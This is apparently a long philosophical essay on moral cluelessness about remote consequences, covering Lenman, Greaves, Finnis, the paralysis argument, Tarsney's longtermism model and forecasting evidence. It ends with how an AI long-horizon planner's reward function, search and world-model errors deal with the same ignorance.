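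Koons thinks Finnis goes too far in denying that reason can ever rank different goods by their worth. He says anyone can see that preserving a young person's life is worth more than trivial play. But he agrees that no single numerical scale covers all goods, so even on his moderate view, a consequentialist lacks the numbers to answer Lenman in general. Lenman gives the reasons that Finnis omitted when he called the side effects of every choice incalculable.

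Lenman argues that people cannot know what would have followed from the act they didn't choose, while Hajek argues that there is no fact to know. Lenman mentioned this second possibility himself, writing that perhaps "there is nothing here for even God to know", but he did not pursue it. A critic of the objective standard doesn't have to choose between the two accounts, since agents can't follow the standard on either. Judging acts by their expected value instead answers both versions of the objection.

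Greaves's argument is independent of the others. It applies to an agent with a single measure of value, two clearly defined options and a world where the facts are definite. It is also an objection to the standard that consequentialists adopt to avoid Lenman's and Hajek's arguments.

Hajek is more hopeful about expected value than she is. He compares the future to a Galton board, an upright board with rows of pegs that send falling balls left or right at random. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but moving the release point left moves the whole heap of balls left. He thinks we can likewise be almost certain that serial killing has worse expected consequences than donating to Oxfam, without knowing what either would lead to. This works if the act moves only the release point. A donor who worries about population growth suspects that the donation also tilts the board, and has reasons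 to expect a tilt in each direction. Because a tilt affects the ball at every row, even a slight one can outweigh the change in release point. Hajek grants that many cases are harder than his example.

### Giving consequences less weight

Greaves argues that cluelessness is also a problem for people who reject consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory treats the goodness of consequences as at least one important consideration. Hajek points out that most people who believe in a duty to keep promises also think terrible consequences can override it, and that a surgeon who wants to act charitably still has to ask whether the operation will help the patient. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that an ethical doctrine that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy".

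Greaves adds that many other theories can be put into a form her argument applies to. Samuel Scheffler, for instance, allows people to give extra weight to their own lives and projects. Once they have settled on the weights, they have something to maximize, and their reasons about the future can conflict as before. The same is true of someone who cares only about their own family. She admits that some theories may not take this form, and that the conflict may disappear when other moral considerations are included.

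Whether the indeterminacy disappears when consequences get less weight depends mainly on how large the remote stakes are. Suppose a promise provides a reason of strength 5 to keep it, while the expected value of the consequences of keeping it could be anywhere from −30 to +30. If consequences have full weight, the total runs from −25 to +35, which doesn't settle whether to keep the promise. If they have a tenth of that weight, the total runs from +2 to +8, and the person should keep it. But if the consequences could be worth 30 million either way, a tenth of the weight still leaves 3 million, and the promise makes almost no difference. A theory can escape the indeterminacy only by limiting how much remote consequences can count or by leaving some of them out, and either restriction needs a justification.

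### How a duty not to harm could forbid acting

Simple cluelessness looked harmless because mirror-image stories cancel out in expectation. But they cancel only if a harm counts exactly as much as an equal benefit, which most non-consequentialists deny. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, conclude that unforeseeable effects are a bigger problem for non-consequentialists than for consequentialists. Their argument, which a journal published in 2021, goes roughly like this:

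1. Almost everything people do affects who is born later, and so brings about many harms and many benefits that nobody can foresee.
2. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit.
3. The reason to provide a benefit is not correspondingly stronger than the reason to let someone else provide it.
4. People have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms than unforeseeable benefits, whether they act or sit still.
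5. So, as far as these effects are concerned, it is better to let things happen than to make them happen.
6. In total, these effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.
7. So people should do as little as possible.

Driving to the supermarket for milk illustrates the first step. The drive changes which children are born, and many of them will grow up to drive. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so every hundred additional drivers will have about one fatal crash among them. The drivers who would otherwise have existed would have had crashes too, so the trip also prevents deaths.

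MacAskill and Mogensen support the second step with a case from Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only road is a narrow path blocked by someone who can't get out of the way. Most people think it would be wrong to drive over one person to save the five. For the third step, they imagine someone with a single vial of medicine, who can either save one person with it or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly the vial should go to the person who can save five, so there is little reason to prefer doing the good oneself.

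A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is if these steps are right. Suppose that harms people do count k times as much as equal benefits, and that each unforeseeable effect is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit of size 1. On average, each effect then contributes

½ × 1 − ½ × k = (1 − k)/2

to the case for acting. For a consequentialist, k is 1 and the contribution is zero. If k is 2, the 10,000 later effects of helping the old lady contribute −5,000, against a foreseeable gain of 1. Even if k is only 1.001, they contribute −5, and she has to cross the road alone. If the helper sits still instead, the harms and benefits that follow are ones the helper merely allows, so they count equally and cancel.

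The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument stresses that the expected harms and benefits may be exactly the same whether the agent acts or does nothing, and that the only difference is whether the agent causes them. MacAskill and Mogensen think paralysis is an absurd conclusion and that non-consequentialists therefore have to give something up.

### Replies to the paralysis argument

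Lenman would say that people should disregard unforeseeable effects. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an effect can't count as unforeseeable just because its probability is below some fixed threshold. Suppose pressing a button has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If the presser then learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, they surely have to reconsider.

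This is a good argument against thresholds, but Greaves's definition of foreseeable effects doesn't use one. Pressing the button makes the deaths more likely, so they count, however improbable they are. Nobody has reason to think that buying milk makes any particular crash a century later more likely than staying at home would.

Charlotte Unruh develops a reply along these lines. In her thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), she defends the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In a later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she explores an exception for behaviour that does not increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning the risk as things stand before the act. She argues that in those cases the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. If so, k is 1 for the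 trip to the supermarket, and the unforeseeable effects cancel again.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar defence and reject it because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be the pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance raises everyone's chance of survival. They still think the town must not use it. Unruh's exception seems to allow it, which some people will consider a serious problem. But most people accept vaccines that kill a very small number of recipients while lowering everyone's risk of dying, so the intuition about the ambulance may be unreliable.

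MacAskill and Mogensen also describe a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. They think that, on standard non-consequentialist views, clearly nobody should roll. The answer seems to depend on details they leave out. If the person who might be saved is already dying and the person who might be killed is healthy, rolling increases the healthy person's risk, and Unruh's exception doesn't apply. If each of them could be anybody, rolling increases nobody's risk and is much less obviously wrong. Driving to the supermarket is like this second version.

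In a note to his article in the journal *Ergo*, Friederich suggests, without developing the idea, a different reply: the paralysis argument loses much of its force if people are not responsible for effects that a small change in circumstances would have prevented. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* appeals to a similarly narrow idea of causation. On this view, a mother caused her child's birth by marrying the father, but her schoolteacher did not cause it, even if it would not have happened without that teacher.

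MacAskill and Mogensen have a case that may seem to refute such replies. A magician presents a box containing millions of hidden mechanisms and says that pressing a button on top will leave someone in the front row dead. Whoever presses the button does harm, however complicated the path from the button to the death. Friederich can agree, because the path is reliable. The dice case is harder for him to answer. Whether a roll kills depends on tiny details of the throw, yet rolling still seems wrong if it endangers a healthy person. He could answer that the danger itself is a reliable effect of rolling, but that would bring his reply close to Unruh's.

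Other replies give reasons to doubt that the argument leads to paralysis. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the first stays there until the second suffocates, the first has killed by keeping still. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this a killing, so they are not totally confident that their argument favors immobility. They suspect that if it doesn't, it requires something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making plans.

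Their own solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The hoped-for benefits are then large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms. This solution is extremely demanding because it permits hardly anything else, though they point out that consequentialism is about as demanding. It also assumes that people can tell which acts improve the distant future, so it offers little help to anyone who takes Greaves's problem seriously. Friederich notes, for example, that cutting nuclear stockpiles might make war more likely, because a country with fewer weapons to retaliate with is a more tempting target.

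Unruh's reply is the most promising of these, but it covers only simple cluelessness. If a donor has reasons to think bednets will expose later generations to more danger, and other reasons to think bednets will expose them to less, it is unclear whether the donation increases anyone's risk. The donor then can't tell whether the stronger reason against doing harm applies.

### Intended harm and side effects

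Natural-law theorists such as Finnis can avoid paralysis in another way. They absolutely forbid choosing to damage a basic good, but judge side effects less strictly. Someone who drives to the supermarket intends to buy milk, not to cause a crash in the next century, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Finnis also says that it is always reasonable to leave some side effects out of account, so the driver may ignore the possible crash.

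This blocks the paralysis argument, which depends on there being a strong reason against every harm people cause, intended or not. But side effects can still make an act wrong. The driver on the narrow path does not intend to kill the person in the way, and would be glad if that person escaped. A government that buries nuclear waste where it will leak in five thousand years does not intend to poison anyone either. Finnis agrees that people cannot ignore such damage just because their intentions are good, so he needs a standard for which side effects count.

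One standard he uses is fairness, as expressed in the Golden Rule. To apply the rule, people have to know which burdens they would themselves consider too great to accept. In a passage Koons quotes, Finnis says reason cannot measure this and people have to consult their own feelings about goods and harms they have experienced or can imagine.

Everyday driving passes this test easily. People want to be free to drive to the supermarket, and they have no reason to think that they lose overall when others do the same, even though other people's trips change their lives in ways nobody can trace. The Golden Rule and Unruh's principle therefore agree about driving to buy milk, and neither requires anyone to add up the consequences.

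The test is less useful when people have some idea of the remote effects but disagree about how much those effects matter. Koons argues that feelings can guide a choice only as evidence that something is really good or bad, so they give no guidance when no option is really better than another. Feelings can also conflict, since the option that attracts someone most now may not be the one they will enjoy most or regret least. Finnis also lets people rely on their commitments, but Koons replies that people can always change them.

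These criticisms seem especially serious for effects in the distant future, because hardly anyone can imagine life near a leaking waste store in five thousand years, whereas most people can imagine being run over. Two conscientious officials could feel differently about imposing that distant risk, and neither could use the Golden Rule, as Finnis explains it, to show that the other is wrong. Counting only the effects that a reasonable person would foresee doesn't settle the matter, since Finnis himself holds that a society's commitments largely determine what counts as reasonable foresight.

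Even so, conflicting reasons about the future cause less trouble for Finnis than for a maximizing agent, because he doesn't need to find the best act. Once people have ruled out intentional harm, unfairness and other unreasonable choices, they may choose any remaining option, as his two communities did when they set different speed limits. A donor who follows him can give to the bednet charity without showing that no other use of the money would do more good. The donor lacks an answer only if it is unclear whether the gift would unfairly burden somebody, and the arguments about population growth could still make that unclear.

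## How far ahead consequences can be predicted

Suppose a donor has some reasons to think that bednets will improve the distant future and other reasons to think they will make it worse. This uncertainty matters more the longer the effects last. If the donation's influence on population disappeared within a generation, the donor would have only a few decades to worry about, but if it lasted a million years, even a slight doubt about whether it was good or bad could outweigh everything the donor could foresee. Philosophers have modelled how fast an act's influence might fade. Psychologists have tested how far ahead people can forecast, but so far only over a few decades.

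### How chance could wear influence away

Moore and Smart hoped that the remote effects of an act would shrink like ripples. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, defends a version of this idea that doesn't require later histories to be similar. He supposes that the world is full of chance events, which could have gone either way given the laws of nature and everything that happened before. If so, an act leaves open an enormous number of possible futures. He argues that for most ordinary acts, the mix of good and bad futures is almost the same whichever act the agent chooses.

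He illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Somebody picks one and tosses it. If it lands the way it is biased, they toss the same coin again, and if it lands the other way, they switch coins. Each result therefore has a 98% chance of matching the one before. The choice of the first coin matters a great deal for the first toss, where the chance of heads is either 98% or 2%, a gap of 0.96. With every further toss, the gap shrinks to 96% of its previous size. After 100 tosses it is

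0.96^100 ≈ 0.017,

so the chance that the last toss lands heads is about 50.8% with one starting coin and 49.2% with the other. The two sequences of tosses may look completely different, but the first choice has almost no influence on the probability of the last result.

Shiller's general argument relies on the fact that large random samples from the same population closely resemble each other. He thinks the futures that an act leaves open are like a random sample of all the futures that were possible before it, because the act affects later history only through countless coincidences with other events. The sample is huge compared with the number of differences anyone would care about. Shiller roughly estimates that the total value of the human future could be any of 10^31 different amounts. A pack of cards has about 10^67 possible orders. If each order led to a different future, one shuffle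 would leave open around 10^36 futures for every possible amount of value.

Identity-affecting acts are the hardest test for this argument because they seem to change history most. One example is the rescue of Hitler's distant ancestor, whom Lenman calls Angie. Shiller agrees that Hitler could not have existed without her. But at the time of the rescue, the chance that her descendants would include Hitler was tiny, and other families could have produced someone just like him. Angie's possible descendants were no more likely to be tyrants than anyone else's. Shiller compares the rescue to putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle. The rescue made Hitler possible without noticeably changing the probability that the 20th century would have a tyrant.

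This seems right about Angie, and it gives some support to the expected-value reply to Lenman. Greaves gives equal credence to the two stories about a future dictator because the agent has no evidence favoring either. If Shiller is right, the real chances of the two are also nearly equal. Whether determinism is true therefore matters more than Greaves suggests. In a deterministic world, each precisely described act leads to a single future, the futures of two such acts may differ enormously in value, and Shiller's argument doesn't apply. Shiller leaves open whether the world contains any genuine chance.

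The claim about random samples is the weakest part of the argument. A pollster who interviews a million people in one city learns a lot about that city, but the size of the sample doesn't make it representative of the country. Likewise, if an act pushes most of the futures it leaves open in the same direction, their large number doesn't make them a representative sample. Shiller accepts that some special acts do this and limits his conclusion to routine ones.

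In the coin game, the first choice loses its influence because later tosses can reverse it. If the game instead ended for good the first time a coin landed tails, a player who started with the heads-biased coin would have about a 13% chance of still playing after 100 tosses, compared with about 0.3% for a player who started with the other coin. Human extinction would be similarly permanent. Later changes in birth rates might or might not reverse a bednet donation's effect on population. Chance may therefore resolve the problem of Lenman's dictators, but it resolves the problem of Greaves's conflicting reasons only if later events are likely to undo the effects those reasons concern.

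### The yearly chance of losing an improvement

Tarsney models this likelihood in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts might affect the very distant future. Suppose someone brings about a lasting improvement, such as saving humanity from extinction. In any later year, something may happen that makes their success irrelevant. A second catastrophe could kill everybody, or, if the person had failed, another intelligent species could have evolved and built a civilization in humanity's place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event nullifying, because afterwards the state of the world no longer depends on what the person did.

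If such events happen at a constant average rate of r a year, the probability that the influence survives for t years is

e^(−rt),

and it lasts 1/r years on average. Even a low rate eventually removes nearly all of it:

| Yearly rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 years |
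| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10,000 years |

The chance of disruption therefore works like a discount on later value, but one based on a prediction about the world rather than on the assumption that later lives matter less.

A high rate of disruption would help Greaves's donor. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 10 and also a later effect worth either +1 or −1 every year until something undoes it. On average, the later effect adds up to 1/r in one direction or the other. If the donor's credence that it is good could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of donating runs from

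10 − 0.4/r to 10 + 0.4/r.

If the effect fades at 1% a year, the expected value of donating ranges from −30 to +50, so the donor has no verdict. At 10% a year, it ranges from 6 to 14, and donating is better on every credence in the set. This becomes true once the rate passes 4% a year. The donor knows equally little about the direction of the effect in both cases, but the direction matters less when the effect fades quickly. Longer-lasting influence makes the distant future more important and Greaves's problem worse.

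### Tarsney's figures

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is research that makes human extinction slightly less likely, for example by reducing the risk from new pathogens. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that come more than 1,000 years from now.

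The research would have only a tiny chance of making a difference. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity spent the next thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its probability of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the probability by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney means this as a very cautious estimate, and most of his other figures are cautious too.

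First, suppose that humanity never leaves the solar system and that civilization produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, roughly as it does now. If we ignore the date when the sun makes the earth uninhabitable, the expected benefit of the research in years of healthy life is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 × 1/r = 0.00012/r.

If the rate of nullifying events, r, is 1% a year, the research yields 0.012 years, or about four days, against 10,000 years from public health. The research does better only if r is below about 0.000000012, or less than one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner than that.

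The result is very different if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney supposes that settlers set out in 1,000 years, travel at a tenth of the speed of light and reach stars that can each support 300 million people on average. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value at stake grows at roughly the same rate. In this case, the research is worth more than the public health spending if r is below about 0.000135, or one event in roughly 7,400 years. With one event every 100,000 years, the research is worth about 33,000 times as much, and nearly all of this value comes in the first million years or two. But if r is 1% a year, space settlement makes hardly any difference, because the research's influence almost always ends before the settlers get far.

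Tarsney is fairly confident that the true rate is below 1% a year but sees no good way to say how far below. This uncertainty favors the research, because even a small credence in a very low rate adds enormously to its expected value. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement and, if settlement happens, a probability of one in a thousand to a rate of one in a million or less. The research is then about 47 times as good as public health. If they also assign a one-in-a-million probability to settlers surrounding stars with computers that run happy simulated minds, the research becomes about 160 billion times as good. Almost all of that value comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹².

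Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if people maximize expected value and are willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. For people who aren't willing, the case for longtermism may depend on debatable assumptions about the future. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

A maximizing agent accepts those probabilities, so it should accept Tarsney's verdict. But the model doesn't answer Greaves's objection, because it assumes that the agent has precise credences, that the research makes extinction less likely and that humanity's survival would be good. Tarsney sets imprecise credences aside and says that the value of survival needs more investigation. Suppose the research might also help somebody create a dangerous pathogen, and the agent can't say whether it raises the probability of survival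 by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ or lowers it by the same amount. If humanity settles the stars and there is one nullifying event every 100,000 years, the value of the research then ranges from about −33,000 to +33,000 times that of the public health spending. The model shows how much is at stake, but the agent still needs to know whether the research makes survival more or less likely.

Tarsney thinks ignorance, rather than lack of power, limits people here. Someone with ordinary human abilities who also knew the objective chance of every result of every act could write a book telling key people how to put civilization on a better course, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. The routine acts Shiller discusses may have no lasting influence on the chances, but a well-informed agent wouldn't have to choose a routine act.

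### What experts foresaw over 25 years

Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Luke Muehlhauser explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score and that the information needed to check others may no longer exist. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy.

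Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report one of the few careful tests of long-range forecasting in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities that borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers chose things that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success.

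The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. They also scored a simple rule that uses the overall frequency of change in that period as its forecast for every case. The rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known those frequencies beforehand.

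| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

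Errors grow with time partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in 5, which makes the questions harder, so comparing the forecasters with the simple rule is more informative. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about a third of the rule's at 10 years and still only half of it at 25. On borders, where specialists did no better than anyone else, the forecasters' error was about two thirds of the rule's at 5 and 10 years but almost 90% of it at 25, when they were only slightly more accurate than the rule.

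The study is small, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Most forecasters spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues say that whatever predictability they found came from asking easy questions in a placid period of history. They also point out how much the scores depend on a single event. The nuclear specialists had considered nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, so their scores on that question would have been worse if one had broken out by 2022. Both groups put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within a century at around 40%, and nobody can fully score that forecast until 2097.

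The results show that some long-range forecasting is better than guesswork, but not that anybody can foresee the total consequences of an act, even for 25 years. The specialists predicted whether North Korea would test a bomb, which is much easier than predicting how everything else would change if it did.

### AI forecasters and short questions

AI systems now answer short-term forecasting questions about as well as skilled people, so someone might hope that they will also predict further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In an earlier round, described in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely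 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, by people who mostly worked alone and hardly updated their answers. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that ForecastBench also gave its forecasters the current market price on some questions, and that none of its 527 entrants, human or artificial, reliably beat that price. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price.

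Tests in which AI and people forecast at the same time also show that the gap between them has nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026.

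All these results concern the near future. A system joins ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and a preliminary ranking after about ten. The results of Metaculus's summer contest were in by 1 December, and Good Judgment notes that the questions in its quarterly contests are short-term by definition. The longest forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored covered a period more than 180 times as long as ForecastBench's 50 days. AI systems may be good at such forecasts too, but none has existed long enough to have a record.

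Human forecasters have the same problem with new long-range predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, it could score 38 near-term questions, and its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on them. No one yet knows whether they are right about the rest of the century.

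A maximizing agent also needs conditional forecasts, because to choose between two acts it has to compare what would follow from each. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It remains to be seen how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how a particular result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Since the agent performs only one of the two acts, nobody can check the forecast for the other. Researchers can get around this for short-term effects, for example by giving bednets to randomly chosen villages and comparing them with villages that got none, but they can't run such an experiment on the whole future of humanity.

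### What better forecasts could settle

Better forecasts could still reduce complex cluelessness. In the earlier example, a donation was worth 100p − 40, and the donor couldn't reach a verdict because p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Good evidence that birth rates fall when fewer children die might remove the worry about overcrowding and raise the lowest reasonable credence to 0.45. Donating would then be worth at least 5 on every reasonable credence. The donor only needs to know enough to rule out the credences on which donating has negative expected value. Evidence that the effects fade quickly would also help, even if it were still unclear whether they were good or bad.

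How much a good forecasting record helps depends on how long the important effects last. A demographer with a good record over 25 years could settle a dispute about the next generation's birth rates. If the effects last for thousands of years, a donor also needs a reason to think that what holds for the first 25 years will hold for the rest, and no existing forecasting record provides one.

No forecast, however good, would supply the common scale that Finnis says human goods lack.

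## What a long-horizon AI planner does with the same ignorance

People who cannot tell which act is best can put off the decision, argue about it or feel uneasy. An AI planner that scores the available plans and carries out the highest-scoring one does none of these things. Its calculation requires some number even when nobody has good grounds for one, and the planner acts on the result.

Suppose a government lets such a planner set speed limits and tells it to count effects over the next hundred years. The planner has four parts. A reward function assigns a number to whatever may happen. A world model gives the probability of each next state of the world after each action. A search procedure generates plans and compares them. Since no search can follow every plan for a century, a value estimate stands in for everything that happens after the search stops. If the search looks n steps ahead,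 the planner picks the plan with the greatest

E[ r_0 + γ·r_1 + … + γ^(n−1)·r_(n−1) + γ^n·W(s_n) ],

where s_n is the state of the world after n steps and W(s_n) is the estimated value of everything from then on.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write consequentialism in almost the same form and note that it closely resembles reinforcement learning. They add that reasonable people can disagree about the value of outcomes, their probabilities and the weight of the distant future. The first two disagreements are close to what Finnis and Greaves object to.

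### Who sets the scale of value

Finnis denied that anyone could discover a common scale for human goods, but he granted that people can adopt one. A reward function is a scale that somebody has adopted. Suppose a higher speed limit would save drivers 50 million hours a year and cause 100 deaths. If the designers count a life as worth a million hours of driving, the time saved is worth 50 lives, and the planner keeps the lower limit. If they count a life as worth 250,000 hours, the time is worth 200 lives, and the planner raises the limit. The planner can do the calculation at either rate but can't use it to decide which rate is right, so the designers have to choose one before the planner starts.

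Engineers can avoid naming an exchange rate between hours and lives, but the planner will still have one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a common method in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. People choose between pairs of outcomes, and engineers train a neural network to predict those choices, then infer a reward function from the network. The reward function will contain a rate that nobody deliberately chose. Grisez thought that people who feel sure which good is greater are relying on commitments they already have. If he was right, the rate depends on whom the engineers asked, and commuters would probably produce a different planner from bereaved parents.

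Card and Smith, who are sympathetic to consequentialism, also conclude that no way of valuing outcomes will be acceptable to everyone. They call valuation "inherently contested and political".

### A short list of actions and a vast number of plans

Designers also decide which alternatives are open to the planner. They might let it set any speed limit from 20 to 80 miles an hour in steps of five, which gives it 13 options for each road and no others. This settles Finnis's question about which options are "available", but only by stipulation. If the designers left out building a railway, the planner will never consider it.

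Even a short list of actions produces a huge number of plans. A planner that chooses between two limits once a year has 2^100 possible plans for a century, or about 10^30. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good alone but terrible together, so a person would have to consider every combination to be sure of the best salad. Thirty ingredients make over a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to consider at one a second. Stenseke finds that most problems posed by the main ethical theories are intractable, meaning that the computing time they require grows too fast as the problem gets bigger, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

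A real planner considers only a small share of the possible plans and stops when its time runs out, so its stopping point depends on its computing budget.

Searching more plans can also make the planner more overconfident. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are in fact equally good, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 better than it is, or about 4.9 better if the planner compares a million plans. This happens because the planner picks the plan it overestimates most, and its errors are likely to be largest where it knows least.

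### Precise numbers from thin evidence

Lenman's and Greaves's difficulties arise in the world model and the value estimate. An ordinary world model gives one probability for each possible next state and cannot represent a probability that could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. In the donation example, where giving is worth 100p − 40, a planner with a credence of 0.41 donates and one with a credence of 0.39 keeps the money, both without hesitation.

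If the evidence doesn't determine the planner's p, something else does, such as which data the engineers happened to collect or the random numbers used to start training. Engineers can look for this by training several models and checking whether they choose the same act. Disagreement is a warning, but agreement gives little reassurance, since ten models trained on the same fifty years of statistics may agree about the year 3000 only because they all extend the same trends.

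The value estimate, W, has the weakest evidence behind it. A program that learns a board game can play millions of games to the end and learn which positions tend to win, but nobody has observed even one world for 10,000 years after a change in the speed limit. The planner therefore has to extrapolate W from much shorter experience, even though W covers nearly all of U, the part of the difference between two acts that comes from unforeseeable effects.

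Even simple cluelessness can cause trouble for an AI planner. Greaves thinks an agent should treat mirror-image possibilities as equally likely, so that they cancel in expectation. A planner's learned estimates may not cancel exactly. If its estimates for two such futures differ by 0.01 for no good reason, and the foreseeable advantage of one act is 0.001, the meaningless difference will determine which act it chooses.

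### Small errors over many steps

A planner makes long-range forecasts by predicting one step, then using that prediction to predict the next. To see how errors can build up, we need a measure of how wrong a single prediction is. The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

summed over all possible outcomes x. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, so it is 0 when they agree completely and can never exceed 1. If a model gives rain a probability of 70% and the true chance is 60%, the distance is 0.1.

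Suppose every one-step prediction is within 0.001 of the truth, whatever has happened before it. At worst these errors add up, so the distance between the predicted and true distributions of whole trajectories is at most 0.001 times the number of steps. After 100 steps, no probability can be off by more than 0.1, which is still a useful guarantee. After 1,000 steps, or less than 17 hours if each step is a minute long, the limit is 1. No two distributions can be further apart than that, so the guarantee is worthless.

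A more careful calculation limits the error to 1 − 0.999^T after T steps, which is about 0.63 after 1,000 steps and 0.99 after 5,000. Errors can be this large if, for example, each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a permanent breakdown and the model leaves this risk out. Each one-step prediction is then within 0.001 of the truth, but after 1,000 steps there is a 63% chance that the breakdown has happened, while the model still assigns it zero probability.

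A forecast can be accurate even when its guarantee is worthless. In Shiller's game with two biased coins, each toss has a 98% chance of matching the one before. A model that puts this chance at 98.1% is off by 0.001 on every toss, so the simple guarantee for the whole sequence becomes worthless after 1,000 tosses, as before. But the model correctly gives the thousandth toss an almost exactly even chance of landing heads. The influence of earlier tosses fades with later ones, whereas nothing undoes the breakdown. So small errors, like the acts themselves, matter most when their effects are permanent.

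Planners can limit the damage by observing the world and planning again. If the speed-limit planner starts each year from the latest accident figures, last year's mistaken predictions don't carry over. But it still has to choose this year's limit using a forecast for the whole century, and if the choice is irreversible, better information next year will come too late.

### When the prior decides

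An agent with unlimited computing power would still depend on its starting assumptions. AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, updates its credences as it observes more, and maximizes expected discounted reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, but AIXI serves as a model of an ideal learner. Its initial credences, called its prior, give more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.

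The choice of prior matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because it changes the number of mistakes by no more than a fixed amount. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that agents that act have no such guarantee, and they construct two priors to show what can go wrong.

The first, the indifference prior, is for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. In the simplest version, the agent has two possible moves, and the prior makes it believe, in effect, that a hidden coin toss decides whether each move gets reversed. Every sequence of resulting moves is then equally likely whatever the agent does, so all its policies have the same expected reward, and only its tie-breaking rule determines which one it follows.

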